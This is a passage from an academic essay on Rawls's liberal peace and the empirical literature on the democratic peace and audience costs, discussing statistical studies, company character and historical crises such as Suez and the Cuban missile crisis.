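The objection is a fair criticism of how Rawls used history, but his hypothesis can be tested. It treats peacefulness as a matter of degree, so countries that meet more of the five conditions should be less aggressive. Wenar and Milanovic quote a rough comparison by the political scientist Michael Doyle. Sweden and Denmark have better social insurance than the US and intervene abroad less, as Rawls would expect. But Britain, France and Italy also have better social insurance, and they intervene no less than the US. Doyle called the evidence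 indeterminate. Wenar and Milanovic add that Britain joined the invasion of Iraq although its campaign finance laws were much closer than US laws to what Rawls wanted.

These cases give little support to Rawls's hypothesis, but there are too few of them to prove or disprove it, especially since Sweden and Denmark are also much smaller than the other countries.

Wenar and Milanovic think that aggression is a normal product of liberal institutions. In their account, interest groups compete to shape policy, and few people at home care what happens in a country with which they have no ties. Suppose an intervention would cost each of 100 million taxpayers $10 and bring five mining companies $100 million each. The country would lose $500 million overall, but each company would have far more reason to lobby than any taxpayer. If the two countries had close ties through trade, history and travel,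 many more groups would lose from the intervention and would resist it.

Democracies often have such ties with one another, so this account can explain the peace between them without appealing to moral character. It also implies that two democracies with few ties could go to war. Greenland was the territory of an ally, and investors and senators reacted when it was targeted, which is consistent with this account and with several others.

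Rawls also included *decent peoples* in his peaceful world. These are societies that respect basic human rights and consult the groups to which their members belong, but are not liberal democracies. His example was Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. One of his criteria for decency is that a society has no aggressive aims, which makes decent peoples peaceful by definition. If Kazanistan invaded a neighbour for its oil, it would no longer count as a decent people, so the invasion would not disprove the claim that decent peoples are peaceful.

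This definition was reasonable for one of Rawls's purposes, which was to ask how liberal peoples should treat a peaceful society they don't consider fully just. But it gives no reason to expect such a society to stay peaceful. Wenar and Milanovic point out that his grounds for liberal peace do not obviously apply to decent peoples, since he gave no reason to think they would be commercial, and Kazanistan has an official religion.

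Förster (2012), in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, applied the usual explanations of the democratic peace to decent societies. She found the theory well-founded but the evidence rather weak, because she could identify only three real cases: Oman, Qatar and Singapore.

Evidence could, at least in principle, disprove Rawls's claim that liberal peoples are peaceful, because he defined them mainly by their domestic institutions and accepted that liberal societies sometimes go to war for wealth or power.

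### Doyle's separate peace

Rawls relied heavily on Doyle's work, but Doyle thought that liberal states were peaceful only toward one another. In a 1983 article that Wenar and Milanovic quote, he wrote that liberal states are no less "aggressive and war prone" than others when they deal with nonliberal states.

Doyle's explanation is partly moral. In his account, liberals respect other liberal governments because those governments represent individuals who deserve respect. By the same reasoning, they are suspicious of a government that avoids answering to its own majority, since it does not seem to trust its public. The belief that protects other democracies therefore also makes dictatorships look like threats. A moral disposition can work against restraint as well as for it. Audience costs are similar, since they bind a leader to a threat as firmly as to a promise of peace.

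This matters for Rawls because, as Mandle and Reidy (2015) note in *Democratic peace*, he relies on the claim that democracies are simply more peaceful than other societies. The historical record he cites, however, mostly concerns the absence of war between democracies.

Rawls's best reply is that he describes societies that meet a higher standard than the existing democracies Doyle describes. The American Academy in Berlin (2023), announcing a lecture by Doyle on the subject, similarly said that Rawls asks more of a liberal people's foreign policy than theories of the democratic peace usually do. This reply protects Rawls's ideal, but the further real democracies fall short of it, the less we can predict about them from it.

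### Where the character comes from

Rawls's view is not a pure rival to the institutional one. He wrote that peace between liberal peoples is possible because they are constitutional democracies, and because this changes what their citizens want. He also described the respect that peoples show one another as an outcome of democratic institutions, much as Kant had traced good morals to a good constitution. Three claims are easy to run together here:

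- *Character causes restraint.* A people refrains from an attack because it thinks the attack wrong.
- *Institutions cause character.* Citizens acquire a sense of justice by growing up under just institutions.
- *Character and institutions need each other.* Citizens with a sense of justice defend the institutions that formed them, for instance by rejecting officials who abuse their office, and without such citizens the institutions decay.

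Rawls accepted all three, but someone could believe that character causes restraint and that this character comes from religion or family life. The claims also lead to different predictions. Suppose a government faces an expected penalty of 4 and has a moral reluctance equivalent to a penalty of 3, and a constitutional change then removes the expected penalty.

If character does not depend on institutions, m stays at 3, and the government still keeps any promise that costs it 3 or less. If institutions cause character, m is still 3 at first but falls as people grow up under the new arrangements. The government might then keep a promise with a cost of 2 for twenty years before breaking it. Good conduct soon after a penalty disappears is therefore decent evidence of a moral disposition but poor evidence that the disposition will last.

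If institutional constraint and moral disposition depend on each other, a change in the citizens can also weaken restraint. Suppose the constitution and laws stay the same, but people gradually stop caring about unjust wars. The moral cost falls from 3 to 1, and the expected penalty falls from 4 to 1 because voters no longer punish the leaders responsible. The government used to keep promises that cost it up to 7, but it now breaks any that cost more than 2.

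### Can a company have a character?

Beitz (2000) observed that Rawls tends to treat societies as moral agents in their own right, with their own interests. One might object that only individuals can think an act wrong, so a "principled company" is just a company with principled people in it.

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can act for reasons of its own, which may differ from its directors' reasons. He pointed to the company's internal decision structure, which consists of a chart showing who decides what and the rules and policies that make a decision the company's own. One director may vote to withdraw a product because she fears bad publicity, and another because he wants to go home. French would still say that the company acted for its own reason if the board followed its procedure and the decision fits the company's safety policy.

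Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a related argument in *Group Agency* (2011), showing that a group's judgments can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose a company's policy is to hold a product back if the possible harm is both serious and likely, and three directors judge as follows.

| | Is the harm serious? | Is it likely? | Hold the product back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | yes | yes | yes |
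| Second director | yes | no | no |
| Third director | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three directors would release the product, so the board releases it if they vote directly on whether to hold it back. If they instead vote on the two questions and then apply the board's policy, the board holds the product back. The company's restraint therefore depends on its procedure as well as on the people.

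A company can thus have a disposition in the practical sense that, although it may feel no guilt, it reliably refrains from acts that are wrong under its own policies, even when no penalty would follow. This blurs the line between the two sources of restraint. A chief executive who wants to release the product experiences the board's procedure as an institutional constraint, while an outsider dealing with the company may reasonably see it as part of the company's character.

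Several things could carry such a disposition:

- Founders can insist on a principle while they have control, but then it depends on a few people who may leave or change their minds.
- Hiring can bring in people who share the principle, provided that the company can still find enough of them as it grows.
- Culture consists of habits, such as whether colleagues thank or avoid somebody who reports a problem. New staff pick these up from those already there.
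- A written purpose outlasts any individual, but somebody has to interpret it and be willing to act on it.

Staff turnover is a bigger problem for a company than for a people. In his account of justice within a single society, Rawls assumed for simplicity that people enter it only by birth and leave it only by death. Institutions then have a lifetime to shape them. Companies recruit adults, who can leave within weeks. If a company of 100 people loses 15% of its original staff each year and grows by 50% a year, after four years it will have about 506 employees, of whom about 52, or 10%, were there at the start. Its habits will survive only if newcomers learn them quickly, mostly from people who are fairly new themselves.

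New owners can change a company even faster, because they can usually replace the directors, who can then replace the managers and rewrite policy. They may also have a strong financial motive, since the more profit a company gives up for its principles, the more it can be worth to a buyer who does not share them. Suppose a company gives up $50 million in profit every year by avoiding a risky line of business, and investors value companies at ten times annual profit. A buyer who plans to enter that business could pay up to $500 million more for the company than one who would keep the principle. The difference would be smaller if customers or valuable staff would leave, and founders who hold enough votes can refuse to sell.

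## Statistics on war between democracies

If institutions hold governments back, the governments under the tightest constraints should fight least, and if peaceful habits do, it should be the countries where those habits are best established. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have tested both predictions on data covering much of the world.

Statistical studies of war between democracies usually use the *dyad-year*, one pair of countries in one year, as their unit of observation. France and Germany from 1950 to 1959 make ten dyad-years. For each one, researchers record whether the two countries came into conflict, along with measures of their institutions, norms, wealth, military strength and distance from each other. A regression then estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of conflict when the others stay the same.

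Wars are so rare that researchers usually count lesser conflicts too. A *militarised interstate dispute* is an episode in which one government threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Many of these disputes never come close to violence.

### Norms against constraints

In *Normative and Structural Causes of Democratic Peace, 1946-1986*, Maoz and Russett (1993) compared two explanations for peace between democracies. In their *normative model*, governments behave abroad as they do at home. Democratic politicians are used to compromising, losing and trying again. But other states can easily exploit this moderation, so a democracy facing a dictatorship adopts rougher methods to survive. In their *structural model*, a democratic leader must win over the public, the legislature and interest groups before fighting. This takes time, which diplomats can use when both sides are democracies.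 A threat from a dictatorship creates an emergency that lets the leader skip much of the process.

Both models predict that democracies will be at peace with each other but not with dictatorships, so Maoz and Russett needed separate measures of norms and constraints. They measured constraints by adding up four scales: how far one person rules alone, how far rules bind the executive, how centralised the state is, and how much of economic and social life it controls. The combined score did not always match how democratic a state was. France under Charles de Gaulle scored low, while King Hussein's Jordan in the 1950s scored fairly high.

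They measured norms by how long a regime had lasted, deaths from political executions and other political violence over the previous five years, and the level of domestic political conflict. They looked mainly at pairs of countries that bordered each other, directly or through colonies, or that included a major power. These pairs made up about 12% of all dyad-years but accounted for 74% of the disputes.

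Stronger norms and tighter constraints were both associated with fewer disputes, even after controls for wealth, alliances, borders and relative military strength. Maoz and Russett then examined the pairs of states for which the two models made opposite predictions. The table shows how often these pairs had a dispute in a given year.

| Measure of norms | Weak norms, tight constraints | Strong norms, loose constraints |
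|---|---|---|
| Age of the regime | 2.89% | 2.11% |
| Political executions | 5.71% | 2.27% |
| Domestic conflict | 3.96% | 1.97% |

Norms did better on all three measures. Across 30 such comparisons, some for crises or wars, norms did significantly better in 16 and constraints in one. Maoz and Russett concluded that the normative model was probably the better explanation, although constraints helped stop disputes from turning into wars.

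This is weaker evidence for moral disposition than it seems, because none of the measures records what anybody thinks is wrong. A regime that has lasted fifty years has well-practised institutions as well as settled habits, and Maoz and Russett admit that their measure of age captures the institutions more directly. A country may have few political executions because its courts are independent. In the earlier decision rule, c ≤ pA + m, these measures could reflect a high expected penalty pA as easily as a high moral cost m.

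Their main measure of democracy is also very sensitive to small differences between strong democracies. They scored each country from −100 to +100, then divided the sum of a pair's scores by one plus the difference between them. Two countries with 100 each get 200, while a pair with 100 and 90 gets only about 17. On their estimates, the odds of a dispute would be 55% lower for the first pair than for a pair with a combined score of zero, but only 7% lower for the second. A 10-point difference can hardly matter that much. But they got similar or stronger results when they simply divided pairs into democratic ones and all others.

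### Elections, checks and civil society

Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell (2020), in *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace*, asked which parts of democracy matter most for peace. They distinguished three kinds of accountability:

- *Electoral accountability*: voters can remove the government.
- *Horizontal accountability*: legislatures, courts and other state bodies can check the executive.
- *Social accountability*: unions, religious groups, charities and campaigners can put pressure on leaders between elections and support their opponents during them.

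The study used ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks thousands of experts to assess individual countries. The data covered 173 countries from 1900 to 2010. An earlier version, *Reassessing the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2018), gives detailed results for 541,560 dyad-years (a dyad-year is one pair of countries in one year). The outcome was the start of a militarised dispute in which at least one person died.

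Leaving out the control variables, their model has this form:

log odds of a fatal dispute = b₁x + b₂y + b₃xy

The democracy scores of the militarily stronger and weaker countries are x and y, each from 0 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that b₁ and b₂ are both 1 and b₃ is −4. For a full democracy paired with a full dictatorship, the terms add up to +1, which makes a dispute about 2.7 times as likely as between two dictatorships (strictly, this is a ratio of odds, but for rare events the two are almost the same). For two full democracies, they add up to 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, which cuts the risk to about 14% of that between two dictatorships. A negative b₃ therefore indicates a peace that depends on both countries being democratic.

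In the working paper, b₃ was negative for each of five indices when each was tested separately. The next table shows how well each index fitted the data. AIC measures fit with a penalty for complexity. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, for pairs left out of the estimation. Lower is better for both.

| Index in the model | AIC | Brier score |
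|---|---|---|
| Electoral accountability | 5,945.7 | 0.0659 |
| Legislative checks | 5,917.9 | 0.0645 |
| Judicial checks | 5,882.2 | 0.0637 |
| Media freedom | 5,876.4 | 0.0638 |
| Civil society | 5,854.5 | 0.0629 |
| All five together | 5,808.3 | 0.0618 |

With all five indices in the same model, elections no longer had a detectable effect of their own. Civil society kept most of its effect, and legislative and judicial checks kept some. In the published article, social accountability was again the strongest predictor of peace, and its effect was even greater when combined with elections. Walsh (2020) gives a plausible explanation in *Political Accountability*. Elections come only every few years, while courts, legislatures and civil society are always present, and active organisations also help voters learn what to punish.

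The differences in predictive accuracy are modest. The Brier score for civil society is about 5% lower than the one for elections. But the choice of index can substantially change the prediction for a particular pair of countries. The elections-only model gave Britain and North Korea about the same risk in 2010 as Britain and Myanmar, whereas the model with all five indices made the risk with North Korea about twice as high.

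Elections may matter more than these results suggest. The five indices correlated at 0.77 or more in 2010, so their effects are hard to separate. The model also estimates only direct effects. If free elections protect the unions and newspapers that restrain the government, a regression that holds unions and newspapers constant would show no effect of elections, even though abolishing elections would eventually weaken the restraint. This is plausible because strong electoral accountability usually develops before strong civil society or strong checks on the executive, according to a separate study by Mechkova, Lührmann and Lindberg that Walsh describes.

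### Is civil society an institution or a disposition?

An active civil society is an institutional constraint on a leader, because protests and bad publicity make a war politically damaging. Hegre and colleagues treat it this way. But it restrains the leader only if members of civil society organisations want to protest against the war. A country with many nationalist clubs could have a very active civil society that demanded war.

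The V-Dem index measures how many people take part in organisations and how much influence the organisations have, not what they ask for. If it still predicts peace, that may be because people in such organisations tend to oppose fighting other democracies, or because working with others teaches people to compromise. Either would be a disposition of citizens rather than of their leader.

One result from the working paper suggests that wide participation in civil society isn't enough by itself. The full index combines four things: how widely citizens take part in civil society organisations, whether policymakers consult those organisations, whether women participate, and how parties choose their candidates. When Hegre and colleagues kept only the first, civil society lost more than four-fifths of its advantage over elections on AIC, a measure of model fit. The test doesn't show which of the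 dropped items mattered. Consultation is clearly institutional, while women's participation may also reflect wider social attitudes.

Civil society is therefore best seen as both an institutional and a moral source of restraint. Its organisations let citizens penalise a leader, and citizens' beliefs determine what they penalise. Hegre and colleagues doubt that it is useful to treat norms and structures as rival explanations, because habits of compromise turn into formal institutions over time. If they are right, the success of their institutional measures is not evidence against a role for norms.

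### Democracy or similarity?

Two autocracies also tend to fight each other less than an autocracy and a democracy do. *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2018) cites a study by Scott Bennett in which pairs of autocracies had a 35% lower chance of conflict than mixed pairs, and pairs of democracies a 55% lower chance. The gap between democratic and autocratic pairs was wider for war alone, which was 82% less likely between democracies than between autocracies.

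Altman and colleagues therefore measured each pair's average level of democracy and the gap between its two countries, which they call the *spread*. Countries with scores of 1.0 and 0.8 have an average of 0.9 and a spread of 0.2, while countries with scores of 0.75 and 0.05 have an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.7. Using V-Dem data, and without classifying states as democracies or non-democracies, they found that a higher average and a smaller spread were both associated with fewer wars and disputes.

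The two measures are not fully independent. A pair with an average of 0.9 can have a spread of at most 0.2, so very democratic pairs are always similar. Separating the effects requires evidence from less democratic pairs, whose members can be alike or very different.

The peace between similar autocracies fits poorly with both of Maoz and Russett's models. Dictators lack democratic norms and face relatively few constraints, so both models imply that disputes between two dictatorships should escalate more readily than disputes between a dictatorship and a democracy. Bennett's figures show less conflict between similar autocracies than between autocracies and democracies, though they cover conflict in general rather than the escalation of existing disputes.

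One possible explanation is that similar governments want similar things. Altman and colleagues find this unpersuasive for autocracies. They put more weight on the uneasy relations between democracies and autocracies, since democracies sometimes try to change how autocracies are governed, occasionally by force. This fits Doyle's account of liberal suspicion towards dictatorships.

### Rosato's case against the mechanisms

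In 2003 the political scientist Sebastian Rosato published *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*. He accepted that democracies rarely fight each other but argued that none of the usual explanations survives a look at the historical record:

- **Norms.** Between 1815 and 1975, liberal democracies took part in 66 of the 108 wars that states fought against colonies or other peoples outside the system of recognised states. Half of the 66 were wars against previously independent peoples and half were against existing colonies.
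- **Trust and respect.** During the Cold War, the United States worked to bring down several elected governments.
- **Accountability.** Democratic leaders who lose wars may be more likely to lose office, but dictators who lose are more likely to face prison, exile or death.
- **Public opinion and interest groups.** Most citizens bear little of the cost of a typical war, nationalism can make them eager for one, and groups that want war can also capture policy.
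- **Slow mobilisation.** Leaders can often act without waiting for the legislature, and democracies have launched surprise attacks.
- **Information.** Democratic politics produces so many conflicting statements that opponents may find it hard to judge a government's resolve.

In 2005 David Kinsella replied that much of this evidence concerns how democracies behave in general, whereas the theory is about how they behave towards one another. His reply is sound for most purposes, since a colonial war was not a war between two democracies, but it does not fully answer the problem for the normative model. Maoz and Russett assumed that democracies give up peaceful methods to avoid being exploited or destroyed, and most colonised peoples posed no such danger to Britain or France. Dyad-year studies cannot easily detect this problem because they cover only pairs of recognised states, which excludes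 most colonial wars.

Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, objected to Rosato's use of examples. Theories of the democratic peace say that democracy makes some outcome more likely, so a few exceptions cannot refute them. If there were 500 crises involving democracies and clear signals of resolve settled only 10% of them, a theory based on those signals would still explain 50 crises.

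They also point out that a comparison has to hold other causes fixed. Suppose that states which signal clearly fight in 10% of crises when militarily strong and 50% when weak, while other states fight in 20% and 60%. Clear signals then reduce war among both strong and weak states. But if 80% of the clear signallers are weak and only 20% of the others are, the clear signallers fight in 42% of crises and the others in 28%, so a comparison that ignores military strength would wrongly suggest that clear signals cause war.

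Their other main objection is about selection. Rosato cited the crisis before the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could not make sense of Israel's noisy domestic politics. Slantchev and colleagues reply that if good signals prevent war, we should expect bad signals in the crises that end in war. To test the theory, researchers must also look at crises that ended peacefully.

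Rosato found only four democratic leaders who lost wars in the dataset he used and said that this was too few to draw a conclusion. Slantchev and colleagues call the small number "overwhelmingly" supportive of the theory, because leaders who fear losing office would avoid wars they might lose. This overstates the evidence, since four cases cannot give a reliable rate of removal from office, and democracies might also lose few wars because they are richer or have stronger allies. Rosato's examples are too weak to disprove the theory, but that does not confirm it.

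### Power, markets and borders

Hegre's literature review *Democracy and Armed Conflict* (2014) concluded that the lower risk of conflict between democracies largely holds up. Something other than democracy could still explain the lower risk.

Rosato suggested that American power, exercised mainly through NATO, explains the peace between democracies. Slantchev and colleagues report an analysis by Gartzke in which joint NATO membership had no significant effect and did not change the effect of democracy. They also note that Austria and Switzerland have stayed at peace outside NATO, while Greece and Turkey have clashed inside it. The statistical result is more useful than these examples, but NATO membership is an imperfect measure of American power. Austria and Switzerland, for instance, may have benefited from American troops who helped to stabilise the region.

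Gartzke favours a *capitalist peace*, in which developed market economies have less to gain from conquest and more to lose from war. Michael Mousseau has defended another version. In Douglas Gibler's *territorial peace*, peace and democracy go together because settled borders encourage both. Neighbours with no land to dispute have less reason to fight, and without a threat at the border they need a smaller army and can more easily become democracies.

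Hegre and colleagues (2020) found that their results held after controlling for these two explanations. That is evidence for an independent effect of democracy, although a control is only as good as its measure, and it is hard to measure whether two countries really regard a border as settled. Peace may also help democracy survive, since a government that feels safe has less excuse to censor newspapers or ban the opposition.

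Adding more years to the data only partly helps. Two neighbours at peace for forty years provide forty dyad-years, but far fewer than forty independent tests. Maoz and Russett checked for this by controlling for conflict in the previous year, and their results barely changed. A bigger problem was that their data included only 14 disputes between democracies and no wars, so they could not compare how well the two models explain why democracies don't go to war with each other.

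The design also doesn't measure how tempted countries were to fight. Researchers record a peaceful year the same way whether two countries had nothing to fight over, like Rawls's satisfied peoples, or one of them passed up a valuable gain.

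## Threats and retreats in real crises

In Fearon's model, leaders who publicly threaten force and then back down are punished at home. The obvious test is to find leaders who did this and check whether they were punished. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) mention one such study, by Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco, which found no extra punishment for democratic leaders.

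Schultz explained in 2001 why a result like this is hard to interpret. The leaders whom voters would punish most severely have the best reason not to bluff, so severe punishments rarely happen. Suppose 100 leaders could each bluff, a successful bluff is worth 3, and half of all bluffs fail. Bluffing is then worthwhile only for a leader whose audience cost is below 3. If 80 of the leaders have an audience cost of 8 and 20 have a cost of 1, only the 20 bluff, and about ten of them have to retreat. A historian who studied those ten would find penalties of 1 and might conclude that audience costs are trivial, even though those costs kept the other 80 leaders from bluffing.

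The same problem affects promises of restraint. A penalty large enough to prevent every breach is never imposed, so the record looks the same as it would if nobody had been tempted to break the promise.

Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think Schultz's argument goes too far. Audience costs can influence a crisis only if leaders risk incurring them, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats. Historians can study what happened to those leaders and look for signs that others feared the same fate.

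### What would count as evidence

Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945, 54 of which involved the United States, for cases in which a democracy threatened an autocracy. They then picked the four that looked most favourable to the theory: the Suez crisis of 1956, the Sino-Indian War and the Cuban missile crisis, both in 1962, and the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979.

Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and then backing down. Such a case would be the best evidence for audience costs, because the public could only be objecting to the leader's failure to keep his word. Voters who wanted force from the start might punish a retreat simply because they disliked the policy.

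### Suez, 1956

On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had been running. The British and French prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet, decided to take the canal back, by force if necessary. France secretly invited Israel to invade the Sinai Peninsula to give Britain and France a pretext to intervene.

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956. Britain and France then gave both sides 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the Suez Canal and demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary" if either side refused. Nasser refused. The allies bombed Egyptian airfields and, after several days, landed a small force at the northern end of the canal. The Soviet Union threatened missile attacks on London, Paris and Tel Aviv. The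 United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars and credit while the pound was already in trouble. Britain and France declared a ceasefire on 6 November and began to withdraw.

Eden had thus issued a very clear ultimatum and failed to enforce it. British polls show what the public thought at each stage:

| Date | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Give Egypt an ultimatum and threaten to send troops? | 34% | 49% |
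| 1–2 November | Right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| 10–11 November | Agree with Eden's handling of the crisis? | 53% | not given |
| December | Right to have taken military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Right to accept the ceasefire? | 53% | 34% |

Eden's government easily survived a vote of confidence in December, although 15 Conservatives who had wanted a harder line from the beginning abstained. The Labour opposition attacked Eden for using force, not for stopping. He resigned in January 1957 because of his health, though some hawkish colleagues may have encouraged him to go, and his party increased its majority at the next election. Mollet stayed in office.

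Suez is good but imperfect evidence against large audience costs, because Eden did attack and then stopped under pressure from a much stronger ally. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the half-hearted operation had fulfilled the ultimatum. Voters may still punish a leader less for trying and failing than for making a threat he never meant to carry out.

The Suez crisis also fits poorly with the simplest institutional account of restraint. More Britons opposed the attack than supported it, but Eden went ahead. He stopped when the United States acted as an enforcer.

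### Why the mechanism is rare

Snyder and Borghard give four reasons why audience costs seldom matter. Suez illustrates one of them, that voters care more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent.

Leaders in a crisis try not to commit themselves. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who studied crises across the twentieth century, found no threats that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" and left the details open. During the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy regretted having said a month earlier that the US would not accept Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba, because doing nothing would now be riskier. But his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the administration had promised only to act, and a naval blockade could fulfil that promise.

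Voters also care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Jimmy Carter was slow to threaten force. By early April 1980, 77% of Americans thought it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum within 72 hours. Carter publicly raised the prospect of military action on 17 April, and a rescue mission failed a week later. By June, 74% rated his handling of the crisis negatively. The public punished him, but it had turned against his policy before he made the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions towards Iran didn't match his words, although they admit that the polls never asked about this.

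Finally, the other side may not reason as the theory requires. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often talked about American politics but does not seem to have withdrawn his missiles because Kennedy had made it hard for himself to back down. Nasser was encouraged by films of a huge anti-war rally in London, so Eden's accountability to the public made his threat less believable.

The Sino-Indian War now looks like a weaker example of a leader trapped by public opinion than it did earlier. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave territory to China. Snyder and Borghard doubt that such a dominant leader was at risk, and note that he favoured a hard line throughout. Public interest in the border had died down by the time he ordered troops forward at the end of 1960. Even if his fear was genuine, voters would have punished him for giving up land, which they would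 have hated whether or not he had promised to keep it.

All of this concerns threats to use force. Snyder and Borghard deliberately left out promises, and a promise of restraint may work differently. At Suez the public disliked the act Eden had threatened, which protected him when he went back on his word. When a leader promises not to do something unpopular, as Trump did over Greenland, the public's dislike of the act counts against breaking the promise.

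### Trachtenberg's great-power crises

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying great-power crises from the nineteenth century to the Cuban missile crisis. Slantchev's *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012) summarises Trachtenberg's argument in three claims: democratic leaders avoid commitments they can't easily back out of, opponents ignore such commitments when leaders do make them, and other factors explain the outcomes better.

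Slantchev replies that some of Trachtenberg's own cases contain the mechanism. In the Second Moroccan Crisis of 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling against France. His government then paid what Trachtenberg called "a huge political price" for accepting what looked like a humiliating defeat. This is one of the better examples of a government suffering for a retreat, even though German voters could not dismiss the chancellor.

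The Fashoda crisis of 1898, a standoff between Britain and France over the upper Nile, is a less clear case. Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his diplomatic letters and could then hardly make even small concessions. Slantchev treats this as an example of a public constraining its leader. But Snyder and Borghard point out that before Salisbury published anything, the public was already furious with France and the cabinet's hardliners were already pressing him.

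Slantchev also finds it inconsistent for Trachtenberg to claim both that leaders avoid public commitments and that opponents pay little attention to them. If such commitments tie a leader's hands, opponents should pay attention, and if they don't tie his hands, he has no reason to avoid them. He has a point, but both claims can be true if audience costs are real and fairly small. Suppose a leader values war at −6 and would lose 2 by retreating from a public threat. The leader would rather not make the threat, because he might lose 2 and gain nothing. But if he did make it, he would still retreat rather than fight, because −2 is better than −6, and his opponent would be right to ignore him. The audience cost would have to exceed 6 for the threat to influence the crisis.

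Fearon's theory only describes what follows if audience costs can grow large enough to make retreat worse than war. When a leader retreats unharmed, the case shows that this condition was not met in that crisis, but it does not show that the reasoning was wrong. This is a fair defence of the model, but it is less useful for judging whether voters actually restrain leaders, which depends on how often the condition is met.

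### Missing documents and missing threats

Gartzke and Lupu also doubt the theory, but in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* they criticize both historical studies for placing too much confidence in the evidence. A leader who plans to use a speech to commit himself has little reason to record the plan, since a public that learned of it would be less likely to punish him for backing down. He may not even be fully aware of his motives. A lack of documents is therefore weak evidence of what he intended.

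This objection is strongest where a historian relies on cabinet papers, as in much of the argument over Kennedy and Salisbury. It matters less for Suez, where polls recorded the public's reaction directly. But Gartzke and Lupu also doubt that most citizens know enough about a foreign crisis to notice an empty threat. If they are right, audience costs may be weak because citizens are uninformed rather than indifferent, and better reporting could strengthen those costs.

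Statistical studies avoid the problem of private motives but have trouble isolating the mechanism. Gartzke and Lupu compare them to drug trials, which can show that a drug works without showing how. If democracies' threats succeed more often, that could be because of audience costs, or because democracies choose their targets more carefully. Whatever made a country democratic might also explain its success.

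The datasets behind the best-known studies have a more basic fault. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that in a large share of the cases, no leader had made a relevant threat. A border patrol that strays into a neighbour's territory may count as a dispute, but it is not evidence of whether threats work. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), they used data compiled specifically on coercive threats and found that democracies' threats were no more successful than those of other states. Schultz's earlier finding that targets resist democracies less often came from general dispute data, so it is weaker evidence about threats than it first appears.

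### Estimating the cost of backing down

If audience costs mostly work by deterring bluffs, researchers might infer them from how governments behave instead of waiting for a leader to be punished for backing down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco did this for 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007 in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*.

In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model, each pair of countries is at peace, in crisis or at war in any given month, and each government chooses a peaceful, threatening or warlike action. A government incurs its audience cost if it steps down during a dispute while the other side does not. Both governments look ahead and consider the other's likely response. Using how often each country starts disputes and how often it steps down first, they estimated the audience costs that would make the recorded actions most likely. They did not assume that democracies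 have larger costs, or that the costs exist at all, yet every country's estimate indicated a penalty for backing down.

They also used the fitted model to ask what would happen if one country's audience cost rose. They looked at each pair twice, once from each side:

- The country would back down less often in 78% of cases, and its opponent would back down more often in 75%.
- The country would start more disputes in 81% of cases, because it could expect to get its way.
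- Its opponent would start fewer disputes in 84% of cases.
- Peace would become more likely in the long run in 65% of cases. If both countries' costs rose together, this would happen in 80% of pairs.

Larger audience costs thus tend to make a leader more aggressive and his opponents more cautious. The resulting peace comes largely from deterrence, not from the leader holding back because his own voters would punish him. Larger audience costs do not always make peace more likely, however. Raising both Koreas' costs by roughly two units would increase the chance of peace between them by 8 percentage points, but raising Lebanon's by one unit would lower its chance of peace with Israel by 10 points. Lebanon and Israel would start fewer disputes, but those they did start would last longer.

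The next table shows how the average cost varied with political institutions and rivalry. A larger number means a heavier penalty.

| Type of country | Average cost | Share of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with no legal means of removing the leader | 8 | 9% |
| Autocracy with a legal means of removal | 12 | 15% |
| Democracy or mixed regime with a rival state | 14 | 46% |
| No rival, directly elected leader | 17 | 21% |
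| No rival, leader not directly elected, free press | 17 | 6% |
| No rival, neither direct election nor a free press | 11 | 4% |

The last three rows also cover only democracies and mixed regimes. Audience costs are as large with a free press as under direct election, which fits Slantchev's argument that voters need a reliable source of information. Among democracies and mixed regimes, countries with a rival have smaller costs on average than those without one, perhaps because voters give a leader more freedom when the country is in danger. A country's democracy score alone is a poor guide to the size of its audience cost, since the correlation between them is only 0.18.

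These estimates are not in votes or approval points, so they cannot show that any leader would lose office. They also measure something broader than the audience costs that Snyder and Borghard looked for. The model applies the penalty whenever a government steps down first, even if it never made a public threat. Anything that makes retreat unpleasant can add to the estimate, including angry voters and perhaps a leader's own sense of honour. In the decision rule, c ≤ pA + m, the estimate may therefore contain some of the moral cost m as well as the penalty A. The two studies do not really conflict, because governments may have strong reasons not to back down even if voters care little about broken threats.

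### Audiences without elections

The figures for autocracies support Jessica Weeks's 2008 argument that a leader faces audience costs wherever some group can remove him, dislikes empty threats, and is visible to foreign governments. That group can be a politburo or a military junta as well as voters.

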